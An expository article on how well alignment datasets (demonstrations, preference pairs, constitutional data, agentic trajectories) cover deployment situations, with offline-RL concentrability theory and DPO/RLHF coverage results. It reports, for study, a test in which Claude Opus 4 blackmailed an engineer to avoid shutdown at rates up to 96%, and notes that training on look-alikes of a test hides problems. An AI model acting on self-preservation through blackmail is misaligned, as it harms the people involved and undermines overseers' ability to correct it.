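# Measuring how well preference and demonstration data cover the situations a deployed model will face

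## Alignment data, deployment and the meaning of coverage

Alignment data are the examples, judgements and texts that developers use to train a language model to behave as they intend. Developers use them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns language and general knowledge from a much larger body of text. They settle the contents of the alignment data before release, but they do not control who will use the model or how common each kind of request will be.

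The deployment distribution gives the probability of each situation a model may face in real use. Coverage is how much of what the model meets or does in deployment is represented in a dataset with enough weight. Weight matters because a situation that appears once in a million examples is present in the data but has almost no influence on training.

A large dataset can still cover deployment badly. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the two resulting models won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The public collections leaned towards tasks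 that can be scored automatically, such as classification and question answering, but those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what the customers wanted.

### Four kinds of alignment data

A demonstration is a prompt together with a response that shows the desired behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of that response. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the responses. Some of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors wrote the rest.

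A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgement about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank four to nine responses to each, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on these methods, that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. He also reports that pairs work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write.

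Constitutional data are training material that a language model generates from a written statement of principles, called a "constitution". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The first is chat examples. Claude drafts a scenario in which a user asks for help with a hard problem, improves the draft, answers the user, and then rewrites the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The second is documents that resemble pretraining text, including discussions of the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. These documents contain no request or reply, so there is no obvious way to match them to deployment prompts.

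Agentic trajectories are records of a model using tools, for instance to run commands or send payments. The model's actions alternate with observations, such as a command's output or an error message. Each observation depends on the action before it, so the agent's choices partly determine which situations it meets next. The records can be long. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture to accompany the textbook, Lambert mentions runs of more than 20 turns in the training of agents that operate a computer terminal.

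### How the data change a model

A distribution assigns a probability to each of a set of possibilities, and a policy gives a distribution over responses or actions for each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training on preferences changes these probabilities, starting from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

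A reward model is a function r(x, y), learned from preference pairs, that scores a response y to a prompt x. Training commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The finished model scores any text, including text unlike anything in the pairs, and the score does not indicate when this is the case. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% when predicting the choices of labellers whose judgements were not in the training data. This suggests that accuracy does not depend heavily on the choice of labellers, but it does not show how reliable the scores are on unfamiliar kinds of request.

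Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model, called the policy. An algorithm draws a prompt from a fixed set, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The policy's responses change as it trains, so the reward model ends up scoring text that no labeller has judged.

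The KL penalty limits how far this goes. It subtracts β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) from the reward, with β setting its strength, so a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy has its reward reduced by 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and also preserves variety in the model's answers. However, according to Lambert's lecture, recent training recipes for agents, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave the penalty out, partly because rewards that a program can verify are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores.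 Arguments about coverage that rely on the penalty do not apply to such models without further work.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling. It begins from the goal of RLHF, reward minus KL penalty. The policy that best meets this goal is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, DPO minimises the average of

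−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

The formula evaluates the policy only at responses in the dataset. The probabilities of all other responses shift as a side effect.

### Density ratios and three levels of coverage

The fraction π/π₀ in these formulas is a density ratio, the probability of something under one distribution divided by its probability under another. A density ratio can also compare deployment data with training data. Suppose a company trains an assistant on 10,000 examples, most of them about billing, and releases it to users with somewhat different needs.

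| Kind of request | Training examples | Share of training | Share of deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 7,000 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Writing | 2,500 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Medical | 490 | 4.9% | 15% | 3.1 |
| Money transfers with tools | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

Billing has a ratio below 1 because it makes up a larger share of the training data than of deployment requests. Money transfers are a hundred times as common in deployment as in training. If the training data had no transfer examples, the ratio would be infinite. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning call the largest such ratio a concentrability coefficient. The table is simpler than any real case because it depends on knowing the deployment shares and having sorted every request into one of four categories.

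These four ratios concern prompt coverage, which is how well the training prompts represent the prompts and contexts that occur in deployment. The ten transfer examples are a gap in prompt coverage. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) call a measurable difference between the prompts users send after release and those in the fine-tuning data "natural prompt distribution shift". They find such shifts in real traffic.

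Good prompt coverage can hide a gap in the responses. Suppose the 7,000 billing examples are preference pairs, each with one clear answer and one vague one. During training, the model begins to promise refunds that the company does not give. No labeller compared an answer containing such a promise with one that did not, so the data contain no judgement of it, however many billing questions they include. Response coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained model, or a better one, would give to the same prompts. The problem is inherent in the method. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) notes that the responses in preference data come from one distribution and the ideal model's responses from another, so any guarantee needs an assumption about coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) expresses that assumption as a limit on π(y | x)/π₀(y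 | x), and observes that DPO can yield a model that produces responses outside the range of the reference policy. Unlike the density ratios in the table, which users determine, the ratio for responses depends on the model and changes during training.

Trajectory coverage is how well recorded sequences of actions and observations represent those an agent will go through. Suppose that all ten transfer examples record payments that succeeded at the first attempt, but in deployment the bank's system times out after the assistant submits a payment. The assistant then has to check whether the money left the account before it tries again. Even if the user's request matches a training example word for word, the situation three steps later matches none. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's *RLHF Book*, gives the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied, at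 every step, by the probabilities of the action and of the environment's response. A trajectory can therefore depart from the recorded ones through an unusual action by the model or an unusual event outside it, and a longer trajectory has more chances to do so.

### Training coverage and test coverage

The discussion so far concerns training data. Tests also consist of a finite set of situations, and we can also ask how much of deployment they represent. Training and test coverage can differ widely, because developers often test a model in situations they did not train it on.

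Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the environments meant to teach harmlessness were conversations without tool use. Anthropic also tested the models as agents, in fictional dilemmas where they could call tools and where one option was to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic found this failure because its tests covered situations that the training data had missed.

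A developer can also train a model on some situations without measuring how it performs in them. InstructGPT's fine-tuning data contained a small amount of code and of languages other than English, but Ouyang and colleagues did not track the model's performance on either quantitatively. The company in the running example would do something similar if it trained on 490 medical examples and then tested only billing questions. If it instead wrote 500 test cases for money transfers, where it has ten training examples, the tests would measure the assistant's performance on transfers but not improve it.

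Developers may try to close such a gap by training on situations modelled on the test. When Kutasov and colleagues did this, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell, but separate automated audits showed no such improvement. They consider the practice risky because it leaves the test much less able to detect a problem that is still there.

### Coverage and generalisation

Coverage is a property of the data, whereas generalisation is a model's ability to do well where data are absent. A model may therefore handle situations missing from its training data, as InstructGPT sometimes did. It answered questions about code and followed instructions in French, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data and it often replied in English. Prompts with a false premise were also rare, and it handled those badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several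 possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the shortage of such prompts was the cause. These few hand-picked examples show that a model can succeed or fail where coverage is thin, but not how often it does either.

In later, more systematic work on Claude, Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the blackmail test and two similar ones, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. Coverage of the test situations was about as good as it could be, yet the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used a much smaller set of ordinary conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These involved no tools and no dilemma for the assistant itself, yet the rate dropped to about 1%. Much of the effect came from the quality of the answers. When the researchers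 skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. Ranking the two datasets by how closely their prompts resembled the test prompts would have put them in the wrong order.

A model's behaviour in an uncovered region also depends on its earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on patterns from pretraining, which in the blackmail scenario would include science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on documents about the principles they are meant to hold before alignment fine-tuning begins. Two models given identical fine-tuning can then end up with different values if their documents described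 different principles. Any measure of prompt coverage computed from the fine-tuning data alone would give both models the same score.

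## Concentrability in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm has to find a good policy from a fixed dataset, without trying actions and observing the results. Researchers study it for fields such as medicine and driving, where testing a bad policy is dangerous or expensive. The theory gives an exact meaning to the density ratio of 100 for money transfers in the running example by relating it to how much a policy can lose in deployment and how much data would prevent the loss.

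### Occupancy

Each record in the dataset covers a single step and holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The probability that a record has state s and action a is μ(s, a). For the company's assistant, the state is the conversation so far, including any output from tools, and the action is the next reply or tool call. The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns. Many results discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

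Occupancy is how often a policy visits each state and action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it with the same discount:

dπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a when following π), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to 1. If γ is 0.9, the first step contributes 10% of the total, the second 9% and the third 8.1%. Two assistants that serve the same users can have different occupancies. For example, an assistant that retries a payment as soon as the bank's system times out will sometimes reach states in which the customer has paid twice, while one that checks the account first will rarely reach them.

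### Covering one policy or all of them

A concentrability coefficient compares occupancy with the data. For a single policy π, it is the smallest number C(π) for which

dπ(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C(π) for every state s and action a.

Rashidinejad and colleagues call this single-policy concentrability and write C* for its value when π is the best policy, π*. If an ideal expert produced the data, C* is 1. All-policy concentrability is the maximum of C(π) over all policies, so it is small only if the data cover whatever any policy might do, even a bad one.

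The all-policy version is older. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, let c(m) be the largest density ratio that any sequence of m policies can produce between the states it reaches after m steps and the states in the data. They then average over m:

C = (1 − γ)² · Σₘ m γᵐ⁻¹ c(m), with m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights sum to 1, and C is finite as long as c(m) does not grow faster than the discount shrinks it. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler condition, requiring ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C for every distribution ν that some policy could produce at some step.

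In the running example, suppose that each request calls for a single reply and that every training example shows the best one. The best policy's occupancy is then the deployment share of each kind of request, so C* is the largest density ratio calculated earlier, which is 100 for transfers. If five of the ten transfer examples showed a mistake instead, the best reply would have half its share of the data and C* would be 200. With no transfer examples, C* would be infinite. The all-policy coefficient is infinite even with all ten examples, because some policy sends every payment twice and no training example shows that action.

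In some environments, no dataset can make the all-policy coefficient small. Chen and Jiang prove this with a tree in which every step offers the same number of actions and every path leads to a different ending. Every ending gives a reward with probability ½, except one that gives it slightly more often. With 10 actions and 20 steps there are 10²⁰ endings, and any dataset has to be spread across them. The size of the coefficient therefore depends on the environment as well as the data. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "coverability" for the smallest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. Coverability can be small even when there are huge numbers of states, for instance in a video game where a few hidden game states generate all possible screen images.

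### How training error grows in deployment

Chen and Jiang's analysis follows an error from the data to deployment. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, let f be the learned estimate of Q*, and let e(s, a) be an error in the estimate. The coefficient first enters when one replaces the data distribution μ with a deployment distribution ν. Since ν(s, a) is at most C · μ(s, a) everywhere,

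Σ ν(s, a) e(s, a)² ≤ C · Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a)².

The running example shows that this limit can be reached. Suppose the estimate is perfect for every request except transfers, where it is always wrong by 1. Transfers make up 0.1% of the training data, so the mean squared error on that data is 0.001. In deployment they make up 10% of requests, so the mean squared error is 0.1, which is 100 times as large. The typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, grows by a factor of √100 = 10.

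These errors cause losses when the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. It chooses badly only if f overrates the chosen action or underrates the best one, so the loss at any state is at most the sum of those two errors. Only the states the learned policy visits matter, and these are unknown before training, so the analysis requires the data to cover every policy.

Sequences of actions add a further difficulty. A record shows the reward for one step but not the rewards that follow, so the algorithm has to estimate those from its own earlier estimates. Fitted Q-iteration, the algorithm that Chen and Jiang analyse, repeatedly fits a new estimate to the target r + γ · (the highest previous estimate at s′). The error of each new estimate is the error of the latest fit, multiplied by up to √C, plus γ times the error of the previous estimate. After many rounds these add up to √C ·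 e/(1 − γ), where e is now the typical fitting error on the data. Adding the losses over all steps brings in another factor of 2/(1 − γ), which gives

loss ≤ 2 √C · e / (1 − γ)².

With C = 100 and γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to 2,000 times the fitting error. The factor √C appears once and does not compound at each step, because C is defined to limit the density ratio at every future step. The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors occur where the density ratio is highest. Most errors will be more spread out, but there is some reason to expect more error where the ratio is high, because cases that are rare in the data have the least influence on the fit.

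The same argument leads to a required sample size. For a loss of at most ε, as a fraction of the largest possible value, Chen and Jiang show that a number of records proportional to

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴)

is enough, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The requirement is proportional to C. This makes sense for the company. A sample of 10,000 requests drawn from deployment would contain about 1,000 transfers, whereas data collected in the old proportions would need a million examples to contain as many. The formula assumes that the proportions stay fixed, and a developer can usually do better by changing them. Adding 990 good transfer examples would bring the coefficient down from 100 to about 3.4, at which point medical questions would become the worst-covered kind.

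### Pessimism

Collecting data that cover every policy is rarely feasible, but Rashidinejad and colleagues show why a naive learner needs such coverage even in a problem with a single decision. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of ½ and makes up most of the data, while each other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If one of these other actions appears only once in the data and happened to give 1, its average is 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will then choose it, and its expected reward will be ¼ instead of ½. More data do not reliably help. For any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and this learner's expected reward is still nearly 0.3 below that of the best action.

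Pessimism means lowering value estimates where data are thin. The version that Rashidinejad and colleagues study subtracts a penalty from the average reward of each action:

b(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of records of action a and |A| is the number of actions. With ten actions and δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 2.2 for an action seen once and 0.07 for one seen 900 times. The lucky action now scores −1.2 and the best one 0.43, so the learner chooses correctly.

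The data need not cover every policy because, with high probability, the penalty keeps each action's score below its true reward. The chosen action has the highest score, so its true reward is at least the best action's score. That score is at most 2b below the best action's true reward, where b is the penalty on the best action. The loss is therefore at most 2b, however poorly the data cover the other actions. Since the best action makes up at least 1/C* of the data, the loss shrinks roughly as √(C*/N), where N is the total number of records. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor when C* is 2 or more. For sequences of actions, their bound is proportional to √(S C*/N) for a given discount, where S is the number of states. The dependence on S limits how much the bound can tell us about language models, since the number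 of possible conversations is enormous.

Pessimism protects against actions that look good by chance, but it cannot make up for missing data. The algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues gives every unseen action a score of −1. If the company had no transfer examples, all actions on a transfer request would get the same score, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them. More generally, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite. The KL penalty in RLHF is related to pessimism because it keeps the policy near a reference policy. Theorists adapt the coefficients defined here for use with preference data.

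### Coverage through features

The definitions so far treat every state as separate, which suits language poorly because most long prompts occur only once and almost any new prompt would have an infinite density ratio. Feature coverage avoids this problem by describing each state-action pair with a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), and assuming the value is a weighted sum of them. As Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial*, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data must stay above some positive constant, which means the data must vary in every direction of the feature space.

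Suppose the company describes requests with two features, whether money is involved and whether the assistant must use a tool. Billing questions have the features (1, 0) and file searches (0, 1). If half the data are of each type, both eigenvalues are ½. A money transfer has the features (1, 1), the sum of the other two, so the learner can work out its value even if the data contain no transfers. If the data contained only billing questions, the smallest eigenvalue would be 0 and the learner could not work out the effect of tool use.

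The conclusion depends on the assumption of a weighted sum. A transfer involves money and the assistant may be unable to undo it, and this combination could create a danger that neither billing questions nor file searches have. The danger would not show up in the data, because they contain no case with both features.

Feature coverage is enough for ordinary prediction if the assumption holds, but not for choosing sequences of actions. Che cites a theorem by Wang and colleagues that a learner may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records for d features and H steps, even when the features span the whole space and a weighted sum of them gives the value of every policy exactly. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion records. One reason is that errors in later estimates feed into earlier ones and can grow at each step. Another is that the data may not include the path that leads to the reward.

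### Leaving a fraction uncovered

A concentrability coefficient is a maximum, so a trivial gap in coverage can make it infinite. If one request in 10,000 were of a kind absent from the training data, C* would be infinite, even though in the one-step setting the gap would affect only that request. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by allowing a fraction σ of the best policy's occupancy to go uncovered. Its partial coefficient, C*(σ), is the smallest maximum density ratio obtainable after setting aside states and actions that make up at most σ of that occupancy.

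For the company, C*(0) is 100. Setting aside transfers, which are 10% of deployment, gives C*(0.1) = 3.1, the ratio for medical questions. Setting aside medical questions as well gives C*(0.25) = 1. If the training data contained no transfers, C*(0) would be infinite, but C*(0.1) would still be about 3.1. The full curve describes the data much better than a single number because it distinguishes a dataset that is slightly wrong everywhere from one that is nearly right apart from a single gap.

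Li and colleagues' accompanying theorem applies to a hybrid setting, in which the learner has an old dataset and can also collect new trajectories to fill in what that dataset misses. The total amount of data the learner needs grows with C*(σ), and the number of new trajectories grows with σ up to a ceiling. If a developer cannot collect new trajectories, the theorem gives no guarantee for the uncovered part. For an agent, the consequences may also extend beyond that part, since one bad action in an unfamiliar state can affect every later step.

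### Good coverage without efficient learning

Even a small coefficient does not guarantee that a learner can succeed with a reasonable amount of data. The results also depend on the set of candidate value functions. Realizability means that the set contains the true function Q*. Munos and Szepesvári point to simple examples in which realizability holds exactly but the algorithm's estimates still diverge. Completeness, a stronger condition, requires that the exact targets computed from any candidate also form a function in the set. Enlarging the set preserves realizability but can break completeness, so a more flexible model does not necessarily come closer to meeting the theory's conditions.

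Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability and realizability together are not enough, and Foster and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Che describes a version in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the candidates include every policy's value function, but the number of records needed still grows at least as the cube root of the number of states. The difficulty comes from misleading records of states that no policy can reach, such as a cleaning robot sitting on a shelf. According to Che, later work showed that the same assumptions are enough, at least for linear value functions, if the data consist of complete trajectories from a real policy.

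This left open whether single-policy concentrability is enough when completeness also holds. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that it is not. Their basic construction has three stages.

| Stage | Actions and rewards | Actions in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | u and v: one pays 1 with probability ½, the other with probability ½ + Δ | u and v equally often |
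| One of many middle states | A single action that pays 0; states in group A lead to end state A, and those in group B to end state B | That action |
| End state A | z pays 0; one of x and y pays 1, and a wrong guess brings −2 | Only z |
| End state B | z pays 1, the most available | Only z |

The better first action leads to group B and the other to group A. The best policy takes the better first action and then z. The data include that first action half the time and always include z, so the coefficient is at most 2. The learner can observe that z is rewarded in end state B and not in end state A, but it is unknown whether u or v leads to B.

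There are two ways to find out. The learner can compare the rewards of u and v, but telling ½ from ½ + Δ takes about 1/Δ² records. Or it can trace the path from the first action to the end state. The data contain separate steps, so for this it must find the same middle state in two records, one showing the arrival there and one showing the departure. With S states, such a match is unlikely before it has about √S records. The number of records needed for a loss of at most ε is therefore at least proportional to

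(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²).

Since S can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, no fixed amount of data is enough for all problems of this kind. In simpler problems, a learner that cannot distinguish two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only about Δ, but here a random guess between u and v loses about ½, because the wrong choice leads to a state where the only action in the data gives no reward.

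The theorem is a worst-case result about algorithms that work from a set of candidates for Q*, and it assumes coverage of the best policy only, so it does not show that coverage is unhelpful in general. It is consistent with Chen and Jiang's positive result because the data in the construction never include x or y, which makes the all-policy coefficient infinite. It is also consistent with the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which grows with the number of states. Complete trajectories do not remove the problem in general. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for them, although the required number is then at most exponential in trajectory length.

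The construction has only four candidate functions, and both realizability and completeness hold, so the failure is not due to a model that cannot represent the truth. Liu and colleagues attribute it to "decision complexity", meaning that the learner can narrow down the possible value functions and still not know which action is safe. Their smaller example shows how the form of pessimism matters. Suppose one candidate values action x at 1 and action y at 0, while another values them at 0.49 and 0.51. A common form of pessimism adopts the candidate whose best action has the lower value. Here that is the second candidate, so the learner chooses y. If the first candidate is correct, this loses 1, whereas choosing x can lose at most 0.02.

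Extra conditions can make learning feasible again, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best in every state, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in RLHF. Liu and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the required number of records grows in proportion to C*/ε², provided that the performance measure includes the penalty. This guarantee weakens as the penalty gets smaller.

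### Thin data and misspecification

A model class is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can represent what it has to learn. Misspecification and thin data can both cause errors in deployment, but more data fixes only the second problem. Chen and Jiang's general bound includes a term for each. One is proportional to √(C/n), where C is the concentrability coefficient and n is the number of records, and it shrinks toward zero as n grows. Another is proportional to √(C · ε_F), where ε_F measures how far the candidate functions are from completeness, and it does not depend on n.

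Suppose the company's model cannot distinguish a first payment attempt from a retry, so it has to give "send the payment" the same value for both. The true value is 1 for a first attempt and 0 for a retry. If retries are 1% of the training data, the best fit is 0.99. If they are 20% of cases in deployment, the mean squared error there is about 0.20. Matching the training data to deployment changes the best fit to 0.8 and reduces the error to 0.16. Better coverage helps because it gives retries more weight in the fit, but no amount of data would remove the remaining error unless the model could detect the earlier attempt.

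A developer can test whether the data are too thin or the model is misspecified by adding examples where the model does badly. If the data were too thin, the error should keep falling, but if the model is misspecified, the error will level off. For models that use weighted sums of features, Steier suggests fitting value functions and checking whether their errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps, which is a sign of misspecification. The two problems often occur together, and Steier lists the interaction between misspecification and coverage as an open problem, since most existing guarantees assume that the model class contains the truth.

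## Coverage of responses in preference data

RLHF usually involves choosing one response to one prompt, so theorists can treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. The action receives a reward r*(x, y), which theorists can learn about only from labellers' comparisons of responses. Song and colleagues consider this simplification reasonable because nothing outside the model affects the response while the model generates it.

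Let ρ(x) be the probability of a prompt, and μ(y | x) the probability that the source of the data gives response y to it. A policy π produces the pair (x, y) with probability ρ(x) · π(y | x), and the data contain it with probability ρ(x) · μ(y | x). The prompt probability cancels, so the concentrability coefficient becomes

C(π) = the maximum of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y.

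The source μ is often the reference policy π₀, because developers often ask labellers to compare its responses.

This coefficient can be very large even when the change in the model is harmless. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the words or word fragments that a model generates one at a time. If training makes every token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.1²⁰⁰ (about 190 million) times as likely. Theorists have therefore looked for measures that stay small when the change does no harm.

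### Errors in reward differences

A large density ratio causes trouble only if the learned reward is wrong where the ratio is large. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that takes this into account. Preferences reveal differences in reward but not its level, since adding 5 to the reward of every response changes no choice. For a candidate reward function r, the error in the difference between responses y and y′ is

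e(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)],

leaving out the prompt for brevity. The coefficient for a target policy π and a set R of candidate reward functions is the largest value, over all r in R, of

(average of e(y, y′) with y from π and y′ from a baseline) / √(average of e(y, y′)² over the pairs in the data),

or zero if that value is negative. The baseline is usually one of the distributions that generated the data.

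Suppose the company's candidate reward functions all have the form w · clarity, where clarity is 1 for a clear answer and 0 for a vague one, and half the answers in its data are clear. Two random answers differ in clarity half the time, so an error of 1 in w gives a mean squared error of ½ on the pairs. A target policy that always answers clearly has an average clarity ½ above the baseline, so the coefficient is ½ / √½, or about 0.7. If the target policy writes sentences that occur nowhere in the data, the density ratio is infinite, but the coefficient is still about 0.7.

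Suppose the reward functions also have a weight for promising a refund, and no answer in the data makes such a promise. A candidate reward function can then have the wrong weight for promises and still make no error on the pairs, so the coefficient is infinite for a target policy that makes them. It is also infinite if both answers in every pair make the promise and the target policy does not, because the promise cancels out of every comparison.

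The coefficient thus depends on which reward functions R contains. If R contains every possible function, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest density ratio. Real reward models are large neural networks, and it is unclear where they fall between a weighted sum of two features and no restriction.

Zhan and colleagues prove that their method comes within ε of the target policy's reward with a number of pairs proportional to

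C(R, π)² · κ² · log|R| / ε²,

where |R| is the effective number of candidates. The factor κ is large when rewards can differ widely, because labellers then nearly always choose the better response and their choices carry little information about how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ² is about 91 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 22,600 if they can differ by 5.

The method is pessimistic. It keeps every reward function that fits the labellers' choices almost as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across these functions. The coefficient is zero when the target policy is the baseline itself, so the chosen policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the source of the data.

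Treating a response or a sequence of actions as a single unit can make the ratio much larger. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, it can reach about a million for the whole sequence. Zhan and colleagues prove that small ratios at each step are not enough when labellers compare only whole sequences. In some problems of this kind, the loss stays above a fixed amount however many comparisons the learner has.

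### Global coverage and coverage near the reference policy

Developers rarely use a pessimistic search of this kind, so it matters what the standard methods need. Song and colleagues compare two conditions, taking π₀ as the source of the responses:

- Global coverage is all-policy concentrability applied to responses: π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) is at most some number C_glo for every possible policy π.
- KL-ball coverage requires a limit, C_KL, only for policies whose average KL divergence from π₀ is below a given value.

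Global coverage is a very strong requirement because it must hold even for a policy that always gives the response π₀ is least likely to give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so C_glo is at least that large.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, because its loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference policy never generates. The table shows the calculation for β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.1 between y₁ and y₂.

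| Response | Reference policy | Ideal policy | Implied reward 0.01 too low | Implied reward 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 73% | 66% | 27% |
| y₂ | 50% | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| y₃ | 0% | 0% | 10% | 63% |

The implied reward is the term β log(π/π₀) in the DPO loss. All three trained policies have the same DPO loss because the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s is the same in each. Yet a uniform error of 0.01 in the implied reward of these two responses moves 10% of the probability to y₃, which is absent from the data. Because π₀ gives y₃ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy scores minus infinity on the original objective, reward minus the KL penalty.

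The example proves that DPO can return such a policy, not that it often does. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that it relies on events whose probability approaches zero, and give a case that avoids this. Their case has three responses with rewards between 0 and 1. The best one makes up more than half the data, and a poor one appears in a single comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time, and if the poor response wins its only comparison, no other comparison corrects the mistake. They prove that for any dataset size from two comparisons up, there is such a case in which DPO loses more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of about 10% or more, whatever the value of β.

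Online RLHF, in which the model writes new responses during training, needs only KL-ball coverage. The reason is that its KL penalty applies to the model's own responses. The trained policy scores at least as well as π₀ on the training goal, and π₀ pays no penalty. The penalty can therefore be no larger than the gain in learned reward. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, this gives

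KL(π‖π₀) ≤ 2R′/β.

A policy that gave y₃ in the example would exceed this limit. The argument relies on bounded rewards, and developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. With bounded rewards, the loss of online RLHF is at most proportional to C_KL · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the reward model on responses from π₀. The corresponding bound for DPO has C_glo in place of C_KL.

C_KL can still be very large. A response that the trained model gives 5% of the time contributes 0.05 times the logarithm of its ratio to the KL divergence. If that contribution is 1, the logarithm is about 20 and the ratio is about e²⁰, or 485 million. The reference policy would give this response about once in ten billion attempts, so the preference data would almost certainly not include it, even though the trained model would give it to one user in twenty. The KL limit also applies to an average over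 prompts, so the divergence on a rare kind of prompt can be far above 1. This is why Song and colleagues have to assume that C_KL is reasonably small.

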